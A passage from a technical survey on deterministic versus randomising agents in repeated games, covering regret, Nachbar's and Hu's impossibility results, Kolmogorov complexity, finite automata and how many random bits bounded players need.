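This proof leaves open whether a predictor with slightly more time could dominate the whole class. Oesterheld and colleagues settle a similar question about choosing well. Their agents consider hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended option and a promised reward. If the promised reward keeps exceeding the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by choosing the recommended option. It may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further short of those promised. To meet these requirements for all hypotheses computable in $O(g(t))$ time, where $g$ is now any time limit, an agent needs more than $O(g(t))$ time,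 but $O(g(t)q(t))$ is enough, where $q$ can grow as slowly as one likes.

The lower limit on the agent's running time follows from a diagonal argument. If the agent ran in $O(g(t))$ time, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option, and promise the maximum reward, all in $O(g(t))$ time. The agent would never follow this recommendation, so it would never test the hypothesis.

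### An offer that depends on the agent's own choice

A single agent runs into the same contradiction if its payoff depends on what its program chooses. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with the *Simplified Adversarial Offer*, which has two options:

- The sure option pays 1/2.
- The risky option pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this very problem, chooses the sure option. Otherwise it pays 0.

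Suppose the agent is deterministic, always takes the option that is worth more, and knows all logical and mathematical facts. Then it knows what its own program will choose. If the program will choose the sure option, the risky option is worth 1, so the agent takes the risky one. If the program will choose the risky option, that option is worth 0, so the agent takes the sure one. In both cases the agent does something other than what it knew it would do, so no such agent can exist.

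A deterministic agent that takes the risky option always gets 0, so it is choosing between 1/2 and 0. This choice is hard only if the agent must know the value of both options before it chooses. Without that requirement, it can take the 1/2, as the agents that Oesterheld and colleagues construct learn to do.

Oesterheld and colleagues call the offer extreme and unrealistic, but they think that games between rational players share its features. When one player reasons about what a second player will choose, the second player's environment contains a reference to the second player's own choice. The second player may also have an interest in proving the prediction wrong.

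### What one coin is worth

In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a deterministic agent can take the sure option. Scott Garrabrant described a case without a sure option in a comment on cousin_it's *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (2014), an online post about updateless decision theory. A predictor simulates the agent and puts a dollar in whichever of two boxes it predicts the agent won't choose, so a deterministic agent always gets the empty box.

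A fair coin is worth 50 cents here if the predictor can't foresee the result, because the agent then picks the box with the dollar half the time. As in matching pennies, a biased coin is worth less if the predictor knows the bias, and a coin is worth nothing if the predictor can foresee the result.

The timing of the coin toss also matters. In another of Garrabrant's examples, someone copies an agent and puts both copies in identical situations. Each must choose A or B, and they win only if they choose differently. The copies lose if the agent picks a random plan before being copied, because both inherit it, but they win half the time if each tosses its own coin afterwards.

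### Should rational agents have to randomise?

Using a coin can raise an agent's earnings from nothing to 50 cents, which might suggest that a theory of rational choice should require agents to use one. The main argument for this requirement comes from the study of *regret*, the difference between what an agent earned and what it would have earned from the best single option in hindsight. Many researchers on repeated choice want an agent's average regret per round to shrink to zero, a property called *Hannan consistency*.

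In matching pennies, a matcher whose average regret shrinks to zero recovers the mixed value, earning at least 1/2 per round in the long run. This is because at least one of the two fixed strategies, always playing heads or always playing tails, would have won at least half of any series of rounds. Known algorithms make average regret shrink to zero if the agent can randomise independently of how the environment sets the rewards.

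Without randomness, no algorithm can achieve it in every problem. Suppose that a deterministic agent faces the Simplified Adversarial Offer repeatedly and takes the sure option in a share $q$ of the rounds. It earns $q/2$ per round. In hindsight, the sure option would have paid 1/2 in every round, and the risky option would have paid 1 in the share $q$ of them. The agent's average regret is therefore

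$$\max(\tfrac12,\,q) - \tfrac q2,$$

which is never less than 1/4. It equals 1/4 when $q = 1/2$, but the agent then earns only 1/4 per round. An agent that always takes the sure option earns 1/2 and has twice as much regret.

Oesterheld and colleagues concede that artificial agents can nearly always randomise in practice. To predict an agent that was trying to be unpredictable, an opponent would need its code, the exact state of its machine, and the exact content of any noisy input, such as a video stream. They still object to requiring randomisation, because they want a theory of choice to assume as little as possible about the problems agents face. An agent could lack any independent source of randomness, and they find it odd for a theory of learning to depend on such cases being rare at present.

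They also argue that low regret can mean low reward. Their example is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which the payoffs depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent takes option 1. Option 1 pays $1/4 + p/2$, and option 2 pays $p/4$ more.

| Probability of option 1 | Option 1 pays | Option 2 pays | Expected reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
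| 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 9/16 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

An agent that minimises regret always takes option 2 and earns 1/4, though it would earn 3/4 by always taking option 1. Some decision theorists would defend option 2, because it never pays less than option 1 once the prediction is fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge this controversy and add a variant in which both options always pay $1/4 + p/2$. Regret is then always zero, so minimising it gives the agent no reason to take option 1, even though always taking option 1 earns the most.

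The same conflict arises in the Simplified Adversarial Offer if the agent can randomize. Suppose a separate run of the agent's program, with independent randomness, determines what the risky option pays. An agent that takes the sure option with probability $q$ then has an expected payoff of $q/2 + q(1-q)$. Zero regret requires $q = 1/2$, which earns 1/2 on average, less than the 9/16 that $q = 3/4$ earns.

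These examples are a good reason not to define rationality as low regret, but they are not a reason to avoid coins, since the best policy in the last example uses one. The criterion that Oesterheld and colleagues propose also has a drawback, because it guarantees an agent only the pure maximin value. In the two-box problem, a deterministic agent can satisfy it while picking the empty box forever.

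### Learning to predict from past play

Players who can't read each other's code might still learn to predict each other from past moves, but they face a similar obstacle. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) begins with the fact that for every rule for predicting the next move, there is a strategy that defeats it. If the moves are heads and tails, this strategy plays heads whenever the rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 or less, and tails otherwise. The rule's probability is then wrong by at least 1/2 in every round. A player can therefore hope to predict only some of the strategies its opponent might use.

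Nachbar asks whether rational players will nevertheless learn to predict each other. His players repeat a game forever and value later payoffs less than earlier ones. Each starts with a belief about the other's strategy, updates it by Bayes' rule, and plays a best response to it. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had proved in 1993 that if such players learn to predict the course of play, their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium.

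Nachbar considers sets of "conventional" strategies, such as all those that a program of limited complexity can carry out. He requires the sets to be *neutral*. This means, among other things, that they do not depend on the payoffs, treat both players alike, and include trivial rewritings of any strategy they contain, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. He then proves that no beliefs satisfy both of these conditions for both players:

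- Each player learns to predict play whenever both use conventional strategies.
- Each player has a best response that is itself conventional.

This holds for matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors however patient the players are. It also holds for other games in which neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, if the players are impatient enough.

This is another diagonal argument. In matching pennies, every deterministic strategy for the matcher has an opposing strategy that beats it in every round. If the matcher's strategy is a best response to its belief, the matcher must be practically certain that it won't meet this opponent. But neutrality makes the opposing strategy conventional, so the matcher is required to be able to learn to predict it.

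Nachbar's smallest example has three conventional strategies: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin every round. A player who thinks all three possible can learn to predict any of them. One best response, which is not among the three, is to watch the first round and then play as if the opponent will repeat that move forever. Suppose that both players use this strategy and open with heads. The matcher then plays heads forever and the mismatcher plays tails forever. The matcher has seen one head followed by only tails, which rules out both constant strategies, so it has to conclude that its opponent is tossing a fair coin and that its losses are due to chance.

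In the version published in 1997, Nachbar states the result more strongly: each player will choose a strategy that the other was certain it would not play. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, shows that the conflict remains even if players can randomise and need only choose approximately best responses. But convergence to equilibrium may require less than Nachbar asks, since it can be enough for players to learn to predict optimal play, rather than everything that a conventional opponent might do.

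Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, assume that neither player knows exactly what the other wants, but put no restriction on the players' beliefs or on how they learn. In their example, the loser of each round of matching pennies buys the winner a prize, such as an ice cream or a bag of chips, that depends on how the coins fell. The formal model adds a small random amount to each payoff once, before play begins. Each player sees only its own payoffs and learns about the other player only from that player's moves.

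Foster and Young consider perfectly rational players with any degree of patience short of valuing all future rounds equally. They prove that if the random amounts in the payoffs are small enough, then for almost all payoffs that can be drawn, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not approach a Nash equilibrium. Predicting the opponent only requires forecasting the probabilities of its actions, not its actual next move, with an average squared error that shrinks to zero.

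The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round. If one player is certain to play heads, an opponent who predicts well foresees this and also chooses a move with certainty. But whichever pair of moves they choose, one player would do better by switching. So if both predict well, at least one of them must be randomising. But a rational player randomises only if it expects exactly the same payoff from heads and tails.

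Suppose the mismatcher predicts that the matcher will play heads with probability 12.7%. The mismatcher is then indifferent between heads and tails only if its four payoffs satisfy one exact equation. After ten rounds there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, possible histories, so the mismatcher could have made only finitely many forecasts, each with its own equation. The probability that randomly drawn payoffs satisfy any of these equations is zero.

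The result depends on the uncertainty about payoffs. If both players know they are playing ordinary matching pennies, each can toss a fair coin and correctly forecast that the other will do the same. Some simple learning rules also lead players to equilibrium in every finite game, but these rules do not require players to best-respond exactly to a forecast in every round. Foster and Young's players may also toss coins, but those who care only about the current round almost never have a reason to, so in practice they play deterministically.

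## Repeated zero-sum games between deterministic players

Hu studies players who repeat a zero-sum game forever, cannot randomize, and can use only strategies they can compute. He asks when they can still reach an equilibrium.

### Hu's model

The players repeat a finite zero-sum game, such as matching pennies, called the stage game. It pays the row player $h(x,y)$ when the row player chooses $x$ and the column player chooses $y$. A player's payoff in the repeated game is its long-run average, but this average doesn't always converge. For example, it swings forever if a player wins one round, loses the next ten, wins the next hundred and so on. Hu therefore gives the row player the lower limit of its averages, which is roughly the lowest level to which they keep returning, and gives the column player the rest.

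Each player also has a *computability constraint*, the set of functions it can use as strategies. Hu requires the set to contain some simple operations, such as adding one and comparing two numbers, and every function made by feeding the output of one function in the set into another. It must also contain a universal function, which can run any other function in the set from its code. These conditions describe an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory and an *oracle*, an infinite table in which the computer can look things up. If a program could calculate the table, the oracle adds nothing, and the player has the smallest constraint in the model, the set of functions that ordinary programs can compute. A player whose oracle lists which programs eventually halt can compute more, because no program can calculate that list.

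The constraint limits which strategies a player can carry out but doesn't limit the search for them, since an equilibrium only requires that no better strategy exists within the constraint. Two of the protections that work in a tournament therefore fail here. Slow code doesn't help because time is unlimited, and a short secret seed doesn't help because one of the programs available to the opponent contains the same seed.

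### Equal players have no equilibrium

Suppose both players have the same constraint, and the stage game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. Two numbers describe what each player can be sure of when it uses or foresees fixed moves:

$$v_1=\max_x\min_y h(x,y),\qquad v_2=\min_y\max_x h(x,y).$$

The row player gets at most $v_1$ if the column player foresees its move, and at least $v_2$ if it foresees the column player's move. For the matcher in matching pennies, $v_1=0$ and $v_2=1$. The inequality $v_1 < v_2$ holds in every zero-sum game without a pure equilibrium.

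Hu proves that the repeated game then has no equilibrium either:

1. Suppose that strategies $a^*$ and $b^*$ form an equilibrium, and let $u$ be the row player's payoff.
2. The column player could use a different strategy. It feeds $a^*$ the column player's moves so far, sees what $a^*$ does next, and plays the best reply. This takes only $a^*$ and some simple operations, so it lies within the shared constraint.
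3. Against this strategy, $a^*$ earns at most $v_1$ in every round. Since $b^*$ is a best response, it must hold the row player down at least as well, so $u\le v_1$.
4. The row player can do the same to $b^*$ and earn at least $v_2$ in every round, so $u\ge v_2$.
5. Together these give $v_2\le u\le v_1$, which is impossible because $v_1<v_2$.

The new strategy simulates $a^*$, but $a^*$ depends only on past moves and simulates nothing, so the simulations do not continue forever. The new strategy is just as easy to beat as $a^*$.

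The failure is also large. In matching pennies, if the matcher earns $u$ per round, it could earn 1 by switching strategies, while the mismatcher could switch and hold the matcher to 0. So in every pair of strategies, at least one player could gain 1/2 per round. This remains true if both players have the same oracle, however powerful it is.

### A player who can compute more

Suppose that the matcher can compute everything the mismatcher can, and more. Then for each of the mismatcher's strategies, the matcher has a reply that wins every round. Hu proves that if such a game has a value, meaning a payoff that the row player can guarantee and that the column player can prevent the row player from exceeding, then the value is $v_2$. In matching pennies, $v_2$ is 1, whereas the matcher would expect 1/2 if both players tossed coins.

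But the game may have no value, because the matcher needs one strategy that works against every opponent. Hu's example uses the horizontal game, in which the players fix their moves for all rounds at once. If the value were 1, the matcher would have a single sequence of moves that earned 1 against any sequence the mismatcher could choose, including all heads and all tails. Earning 1 against all heads requires the matcher's share of heads to tend to 1, and earning 1 against all tails requires the same of its share of tails. The two shares add up to 1, so no sequence does both. The best the matcher can guarantee against these two opponents is 1/2, although it could earn 1 against either if it knew which one it faced.

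In the vertical game, where the players move round by round, the matcher can find out. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, study opponents that run in *polynomial time*, meaning that they choose their move in round $r$ in time at most a constant times a fixed power of $r$. They prove that in matching pennies a single computable strategy is a best response to every such opponent.

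A strategy of this kind can work by elimination. The matcher lists all polynomial-time strategies, which it can do by putting a time limit on each program. In each round it runs the first program still on the list and plays that program's move. If the move doesn't match the opponent's, it crosses the program off. If the real opponent is number 1,000 on the list, the matcher loses at most 999 rounds in an infinite game, and its average payoff tends to 1. The mismatcher cannot prevent this, so any strategy it picks is in equilibrium with the matcher's.

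An ordinary program can't use this method against all ordinary programs, because it can't list exactly those that always produce a move. If it could, two such players would each be able to beat the other, which is impossible. A matcher with a halting oracle can use the method. Before it runs a program from the list, it uses the oracle to check whether that program will halt on the moves so far, and removes the program if not.

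*Unpredictability of complex (pure) strategies* (Hu, 2014), the published version of the 2008 paper, shows that if one player's oracle is sufficiently more complex than the other's, an equilibrium exists in which the stronger player fully exploits the weaker. The 2008 draft had concluded from its example that an equilibrium requires each player to compute something the other cannot. That condition is still necessary for an equilibrium in which both players get the mixed value of the stage game.

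### Sequences that cannot be compressed

It isn't enough for each player to have a function that the other lacks, because an uncomputable sequence can still be easy to guess. For example, a player might choose heads in every round except rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where it consults an uncomputable table.

Hu's condition uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest description of an object. A million moves that alternate between heads and tails have a short description, since a one-line program prints them. Most sequences have no such description. There are $2^T$ sequences of $T$ moves, but fewer than $2^{T-b}$ bit strings shorter than $T-b$ bits. So fewer than one sequence in 1,024 has a description shorter than $T-10$ bits, whatever method of description we use.

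For an infinite sequence $\xi$, Hu looks at its first $T$ moves, $\xi[T]$. He writes $K_f(\xi[T])$ for the length of their shortest description under a method $f$. A method turns strings of bits into sequences of moves, and no valid description may be the beginning of another, so that the reader knows where each one ends. The sequence is *complex* relative to a player if, for every method $f$ that the player can compute, there is a constant $b$ such that

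$$K_f(\xi[T])\;\ge\;T-b\quad\text{for every } T.$$

In other words, no method available to that player ever saves more than a fixed number of bits, however long the sequence runs.

A sequence that is hard to compress is also hard to predict. If an opponent had a program that guessed 60% of a player's moves correctly, the program and a list of the rounds it got wrong would together describe all the moves. With 40% of the guesses wrong, an efficient code for the errors takes about 0.971 bits per round instead of 1. Over a million rounds this saves about 29,000 bits, far more than the length of most prediction programs, and the saving keeps growing as play continues. No such program can exist for a sequence that cannot be compressed this way.

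Two players are *mutually complex* if each can compute a sequence that is complex relative to the other. Hu proves that the vertical and horizontal games then both have an equilibrium, and that the value of each is the mixed value of the stage game. In matching pennies, each player reads its sequence as a list of heads and tails and ignores the opponent's moves. As with the time-limited definition of randomness, the matcher can't pick out an infinite set of rounds in which the mismatcher favours one face, so the matcher's average payoff tends to 1/2. If the stage game requires other probabilities, such as thirds in rock-paper-scissors, the player can compute a suitable sequence of moves from its complex sequence of bits.

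Complexity can also measure how long a program must be to beat a given opponent. In the proof for equal players, the winning reply contains the entire strategy it beats. *Game Derandomization* (2024) considers shorter replies. For every computable deterministic opponent and every sufficiently large number of rounds $N$, some computable deterministic player finishes ahead by more than a constant times $\sqrt N$. Up to logarithmic terms, this player's complexity is at most the complexity of the number of actions in the stage game, plus the information that the opponent, the game and $N$ contain about which programs halt. That information can be very small even when the opponent's code is long. But a moderately lucky coin-tosser would also have a lead of order $\sqrt N$, and in a long game such a lead may come to almost nothing per round.

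### Equilibrium play that looks biased

Economists have run statistical tests for randomness on records of tennis serves and penalty kicks to find out whether professional players mix as equilibrium theory requires. Some have taken a failed test as evidence against equilibrium, but Hu argues that this doesn't follow.

Hu defines a test, after the logician Per Martin-Löf, as a property that the opponent's functions can detect and that a sequence of coin tosses would have with probability zero. If the players are mutually complex, each has an equilibrium strategy that passes every such test. To an outsider with only an ordinary computer, the players' moves then look like two independent series of random draws. Conversely, if each player can compute a sequence that passes all the other's tests for some genuine mix of moves, the players must be mutually complex. Hu concludes that the usual assumption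 that players can randomise independently is very strong.

However, equilibrium doesn't require a player to pass all these tests. An opponent can profit only if it can pick out a set of rounds in which the frequencies of the moves differ from the equilibrium mix. Any sequence that prevents this is sufficient, including Jean Ville's, in which tails never outnumber heads.

Hu's general construction gives an example with simpler arithmetic. In matching pennies, the player uses its complex sequence to imitate a coin whose bias slowly disappears. After the early rounds, the coin lands heads in round $t$ with probability about $1/2-1/\sqrt t$, which is 0.49 in round 10,000 and 0.499 in round 1,000,000. After a million rounds, the record will have about 4,000 more tails than heads. A fair coin would typically give a difference of about 1,000 one way or the other, so a standard test would reject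 the hypothesis that the coin was fair. An opponent who always bet on tails would win about 2,000 more rounds than one who broke even, or 0.002 more per round. This average advantage shrinks to zero, so the strategy is an equilibrium strategy in the infinite game.

This is weaker evidence about tennis than it may seem. The result holds because the long-run average is unaffected by any finite number of rounds, but a tennis player cares about today's match and would value the 2,000 extra wins. The example does show that a test is relevant to equilibrium only if failing it gives the opponent a way to gain, and that the gain can be far too small to matter even when the statistical evidence of bias is overwhelming.

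### What mutual complexity requires

A sequence that is complex relative to a player is one that the player can't compute. Every player in the model can compute whatever an ordinary program can, so mutual complexity requires each player to have an uncomputable oracle, and two actual programs can't satisfy it. Both programs have at most the smallest constraint, so by the proof for equal players they have no equilibrium.

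If each player has its own infinite list of fair coin tosses as an oracle, the two players are mutually complex with probability 1. Hu uses this to prove that uncountably many such pairs exist. It also suggests a deflationary reading of the theorem, in which the players are deterministic but the equilibrium works as if each had made all its coin tosses before the game and kept them secret.

Hu's results also depend on the players' patience. If players discount later rounds by any fixed factor, the vertical and horizontal games have no equilibrium, whatever oracles the players have. For example, if each round counts for 99% as much as the one before, the rounds after the 459th carry less than 1% of the total weight. For any strategy the opponent uses, some list of 459 moves beats it in each of the first 459 rounds, and even the weakest player can store such a list. Each player therefore has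 a reply that earns at least 0.99 of the 1 at stake. An equilibrium would have to give both players at least that much, which is impossible. The ordinary repeated game, where players toss coins, still has an equilibrium under discounting because a stored list can't predict future tosses.

The same difficulty affects games with a fixed number of rounds. Hu thinks his approach could extend to them if the players could not compute some functions that ordinary programs can. But the complexity of a finite sequence depends on which machine reads its description, so the results would too.

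### Finite automata

An older approach models each player as a *finite automaton*, which has much less computing power than an ordinary program. It has a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the next state depends on the current state and the opponent's last move. Two states are enough to alternate between heads and tails, or to play tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

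Without outside input, an automaton must eventually repeat itself, because it runs out of new states. *Will AI Trade?* (2025) points out that this applies to any Turing machine with finite memory. Two automata that play each other also fall into a cycle. If they have 10 and 12 states, there are only 120 combinations, so play starts to repeat within 120 rounds.

Hu's argument for equal players also applies here. In matching pennies, for any automaton with $n$ states, another automaton with $n$ states can track its opponent's state and always play the winning reply. So if each player must choose a single machine with at most $n$ states, there is no equilibrium.

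Theorists of automata avoid this problem by letting players choose their machines at random. There are finitely many machines with $n$ states, so Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. Each machine is deterministic once play begins, so the random choice of machine acts as a kind of private seed. According to Hu, a player with substantially stronger computing power in Elchanan Ben-Porath's 1993 paper on repeated games with finite automata gets the same payoff, $v_2$, as the stronger player in Hu's own model.

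A simple calculation for matching pennies gives an idea of how much stronger the machine has to be. The weaker player tosses a coin $n$ times before the game and builds a machine with $n$ states that plays the results in order, over and over. The opponent has a machine with $m$ states. It begins each run of $n$ rounds in one of those states. From any particular starting state, its guesses are guesses about fresh coin tosses, so the chance that more than a share $1/2+\varepsilon$ of them are right is at most $e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. The chance that this happens from any of the $m$ starting states is therefore at most

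$$m\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

With $n=10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the exponential factor is about $2\times10^{-22}$, so an opponent with $10^{19}$ states has less than one chance in 500 of winning more than 55% of the rounds in the long run. An opponent can overcome this protection only if $m$ grows exponentially with $n$.

An exponentially larger machine is also sufficient against this strategy. The opponent can use separate states for every possible record of the first $n$ rounds, then replay the recorded moves. This takes about $(n+1)2^n$ states, or about 11,000 for a cycle of 10 moves.

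The gap is exponential because it counts states. Measured in bits, the opponent needs only about as much memory as the weaker player's list takes up. A computer with just 64 bits of memory has more than $10^{19}$ states. Recording 10,000 moves takes 10,000 bits, which a cheap computer has, but an automaton would need at least $2^{10{,}000}$ states to do it.

Fortnow and Whang reach a similar conclusion about programs that can use the whole record of play. In matching pennies, one deterministic polynomial-time strategy is a best response to every finite automaton, and its average payoff approaches the best possible within a number of rounds polynomial in the number of states. Choosing the automaton at random doesn't help the weaker player, because the program learns to beat every automaton it might choose. However, Fortnow and Whang also show that there is no best response to one automaton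 that tosses coins during play, even in matching pennies. Neyman and Okada (1999), in *Strategic entropy and complexity in repeated games*, study the value of games between automata using the entropy of a player's mixed strategy, a measure of its randomness.

### When finding a reply is harder than running the strategy

In matching pennies, a program can simulate its opponent and play the winning reply in little more time than the opponent uses. Hu's argument for equal players therefore also covers two deterministic players who may use any polynomial amount of time. If a strategy runs in polynomial time, so does the program that beats it this way, so no pair of strategies is stable. The argument does not carry over to an exact limit, such as $r^2$ steps in round $r$, because the replying program may need slightly more than $r^2$ steps. The hashing program in the rock-paper-scissors tournament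 relies on its opponents not having enough time to simulate it and reply.

Finding a best reply is easy in matching pennies because the best available payoff is 1 whether the opponent plays heads or tails. The opponent therefore can't reward or punish the player for earlier moves. It can in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where, with Fortnow and Whang's payoffs, the best reply earns 4 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. A player may have to accept a lower payoff now to earn more later, so choosing the best reply in each round may not maximize its total payoff.

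Fortnow and Whang give an opponent that works like a combination lock. It defects until the player has made one particular sequence of moves, then cooperates for as long as the player defects. With 21 states, the lock can have any of about a million combinations of 20 moves. Any strategy will fail to enter at least one of these combinations in the first million rounds. Until the player enters the right combination, it earns at most 1 per round instead of 4. A player who knew the opponent's code could read the combination from it, so the difficulty here is in learning the combination.

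Knowing an opponent's code doesn't always help. In *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, Chen and Tang (2015) study how hard it is to find the best reply to a known program in an $n$-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. The opponent runs in polynomial time, and a clock stops it if it runs too long. They ask whether any strategy can earn at least $k$ points against it.

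Chen, Tang and Wang (2017) explain the construction in a longer paper, also titled *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*. The opponent's program contains a logical formula with many true-or-false variables. It uses the player's opening moves to set the variables, one move per variable. If these values make the formula true, the opponent cooperates in all the remaining rounds; otherwise it defects.

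Suppose the formula has 100 variables and the game lasts 1,000 rounds. A player who opens with a correct assignment can defect against a cooperator for the remaining 900 rounds and earn 4,500 points. Anyone else earns at most 900 points in those rounds. The opponent can check the assignment quickly, but the player has to find it among $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possibilities. Finding such assignments is *NP-complete*, meaning that a fast general method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. If P differs from NP, no polynomial-time method can find the best reply to every polynomial-time opponent.

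A best reply is easy to play once somebody has found it, because a program can store the moves in a list. The existence of this list is enough to rule out an equilibrium in Hu's sense, even if nobody could ever find the list. For players who have to work out their own replies, the lack of such an equilibrium may matter less than how much computation the search takes.

The search becomes even harder when the opponent has more computing power. Chen and Tang consider an opponent that can solve NP-complete problems instantly. Finding the best reply to it is complete for the next level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, a sequence of problem classes in which most computer scientists believe each level is harder than the one below. At every level, finding the best reply to a strategy is a problem one level above computing the strategy itself.

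The results differ when memory is limited. Chen and colleagues model a player that keeps a fixed number of bits between rounds and updates them after each move. Finding the best reply to such a player is complete for *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A player with polynomially more memory can therefore find the reply. But under a standard conjecture about memory-limited computation, in at least one version of the model, even carrying out the reply can require more than any constant multiple of the opponent's memory. In matching pennies, by contrast, an automaton needs no more states than its opponent to beat it.

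If the game goes on forever and the players have no time limit, it may be impossible for any program to play the best reply to its opponent. Vicki Knoblauch proved this for the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in 1994. For example, an opponent can number all programs and treat the player's moves in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on as predictions of what each program in turn will output if it halts. Cooperating predicts 0 and defecting predicts 1. The opponent runs all the programs in the background, a few steps at a time, and cooperates until one of them halts with an output that contradicts the player's prediction. It then defects forever.

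Some infinite sequence of answers is never wrong, and a player who used it could defect in all the other rounds and average the temptation payoff. But no program can produce such a sequence. If one did, another program could look up the answer about itself and output the other number. So every computable player eventually gives a wrong answer that the opponent detects, and from then on it earns no more than the mutual-defection payoff. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (2020) shows which two-player games allow a computable strategy whose best response exists but is uncomputable, when players care about their long-run average payoff.

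Fortnow and Whang strengthen Knoblauch's result with an opponent that runs in polynomial time and leaves every computable player well short of the best payoff, even after a grace period in which the player's mistakes don't count. These results apply to any game with two actions each in which the player's best available payoff depends on what the opponent does, including some zero-sum games. If matching on heads paid the matcher 2 and matching on tails paid 1, the mismatcher could reward the matcher by playing heads. It would have no reason to, since the reward would come out of its own payoff, but finding a best reply to such a program would be just as hard for the matcher.

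Limits on computing change which pairs of strategies are in equilibrium, because players can't always compute or carry out a best reply. Chen and Tang call a pair an equilibrium for a given time limit if both strategies respect the limit and neither player can gain by switching to another strategy that does. A strategy that a more powerful opponent could exploit may be safe when everyone knows that the actual opponent lacks the time to exploit it. Chen and Tang prove that for limits such as $n^2$ and $n^3$ steps in round $n$, some pairs are equilibria only under the tighter limit and others only under the looser one.

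## How many random bits a bounded player needs

Repeated matching pennies has an equilibrium when both players toss a coin in every round, but not when they are deterministic and equally powerful. A player who tosses only a few coins before the game and keeps the results as a private seed is an intermediate case.

### Eliminating seeds

Suppose the mismatcher draws a private seed of 20 bits and computes 1,000 moves from it. The matcher knows the program but not the seed, which could be any of $2^{20}$ values. With enough time, it can keep a list of the seeds that fit the play so far and always play the face that most of them produce next. Each wrong guess at least halves the list, so the matcher loses at most 20 of the 1,000 rounds. Its average payoff is therefore at least 0.98, compared with a mixed value of 1/2.

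If the mismatcher has a seed of $k$ random bits, the matcher loses at most $k$ rounds. When $k = 0$, the mismatcher is deterministic and the matcher wins all 1,000 rounds. When $k = 1{,}000$, the seed supplies a random bit for every round, so the bound no longer limits the matcher's losses.

The method also works if the mismatcher reacts to earlier moves, since the matcher can give every copy of the program the moves played so far. For a 20-bit seed, the matcher computes at most about a billion moves, which is easy, but each extra bit doubles the work.

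### What a missing coin costs

Budinich and Fortnow calculate this method's average gain, scoring a win as +1 and a loss as −1. The mixed value is therefore 0, and every gain is twice as large as on the 1-and-0 scale. If a player has at most $n(1-\gamma)$ random bits for $n$ rounds, its opponent has a deterministic strategy that gains at least $\gamma$ per round on average.

The proof follows a single quantity, the matcher's total winnings minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of seeds on its list. Suppose that a share $p$ of these seeds produces the more common face. The matcher then expects to win $2p-1$ points in this round. The logarithm falls on average by

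$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is the *entropy* of the mismatcher's move, or the average number of bits of information that the move reveals. Since $H(p)\ge 2(1-p)$ when $p$ is between 1/2 and 1, the two changes together add at least 1 to the quantity in each round. The quantity starts at $-k$ and never exceeds the winnings, so after $n$ rounds the matcher expects to have won at least $n-k$ points. With a 20-bit seed and 1,000 rounds this is 980 points, or 990 wins and 10 losses. On average, then, the matcher makes at most half as many mistakes as in the worst case.

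The game therefore has no exact Nash equilibrium if either player is even one coin short. The other player could earn more than 0, and the player who is short could still earn at least 0 by the same method. In an equilibrium, each player would have to earn at least what they could get this way, so their payoffs would add up to more than 0. This is impossible because the payoffs always add up to 0.

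Budinich and Fortnow therefore turn to approximate equilibria. In a *$\gamma$-Nash equilibrium*, neither player can gain more than $\gamma$ by switching strategies. They prove that when both players have the same number of coins, such an equilibrium exists if and only if each has at least $n(1-\gamma)$ coins. For example, if both have 900 coins for 1,000 rounds, they can toss one in each of the first 900 rounds. In the last 100, one player always plays heads while the other alternates between heads and tails, so each wins 50. Either player could raise its average payoff by at most 0.1, by switching strategies to win all of the last 100 rounds.

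A finite number of coin tosses can also be enough for an infinite game if later rounds count for less. Suppose the first round is worth 1 point and each later round is worth 99% as much as the one before, so all the rounds together are worth 100 points. If each player tosses one coin in each of the first 917 rounds and then plays predictably, neither can gain more than 0.01 points in total by exploiting the other.

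### Games in which one coin is enough

Players in a repeated zero-sum game cannot save random bits by rewarding or punishing each other. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2018) proves this for every finite two-player zero-sum game. If every equilibrium of a single round requires a player's move to have at least $\beta$ bits of entropy, then every equilibrium of $n$ rounds requires at least $n\beta$ bits. In rock-paper-scissors, $\beta$ is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.585, so 1,000 rounds require about 1,585 bits.

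If the players do not play a single-round equilibrium in some round, one of them can gain in that round by switching. It can then play its safe mixed strategy, which guarantees the value of the game in every remaining round, so the opponent cannot punish the switch. Approximate equilibria have the same problem, because a player whose entropy falls short of $n\beta$ by a fixed percentage loses at least a fixed amount per round to an opponent with unlimited computing time.

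In other games, players can threaten each other instead of tossing coins. Hubáček and colleagues add two actions to matching pennies:

| | Cooperate | Heads | Tails | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | −3, 6 | −3, 6 | −3, −3 |
| **Heads** | 6, −3 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| **Tails** | 6, −3 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −3, −3 |
| **Punish** | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | −4, −4 |

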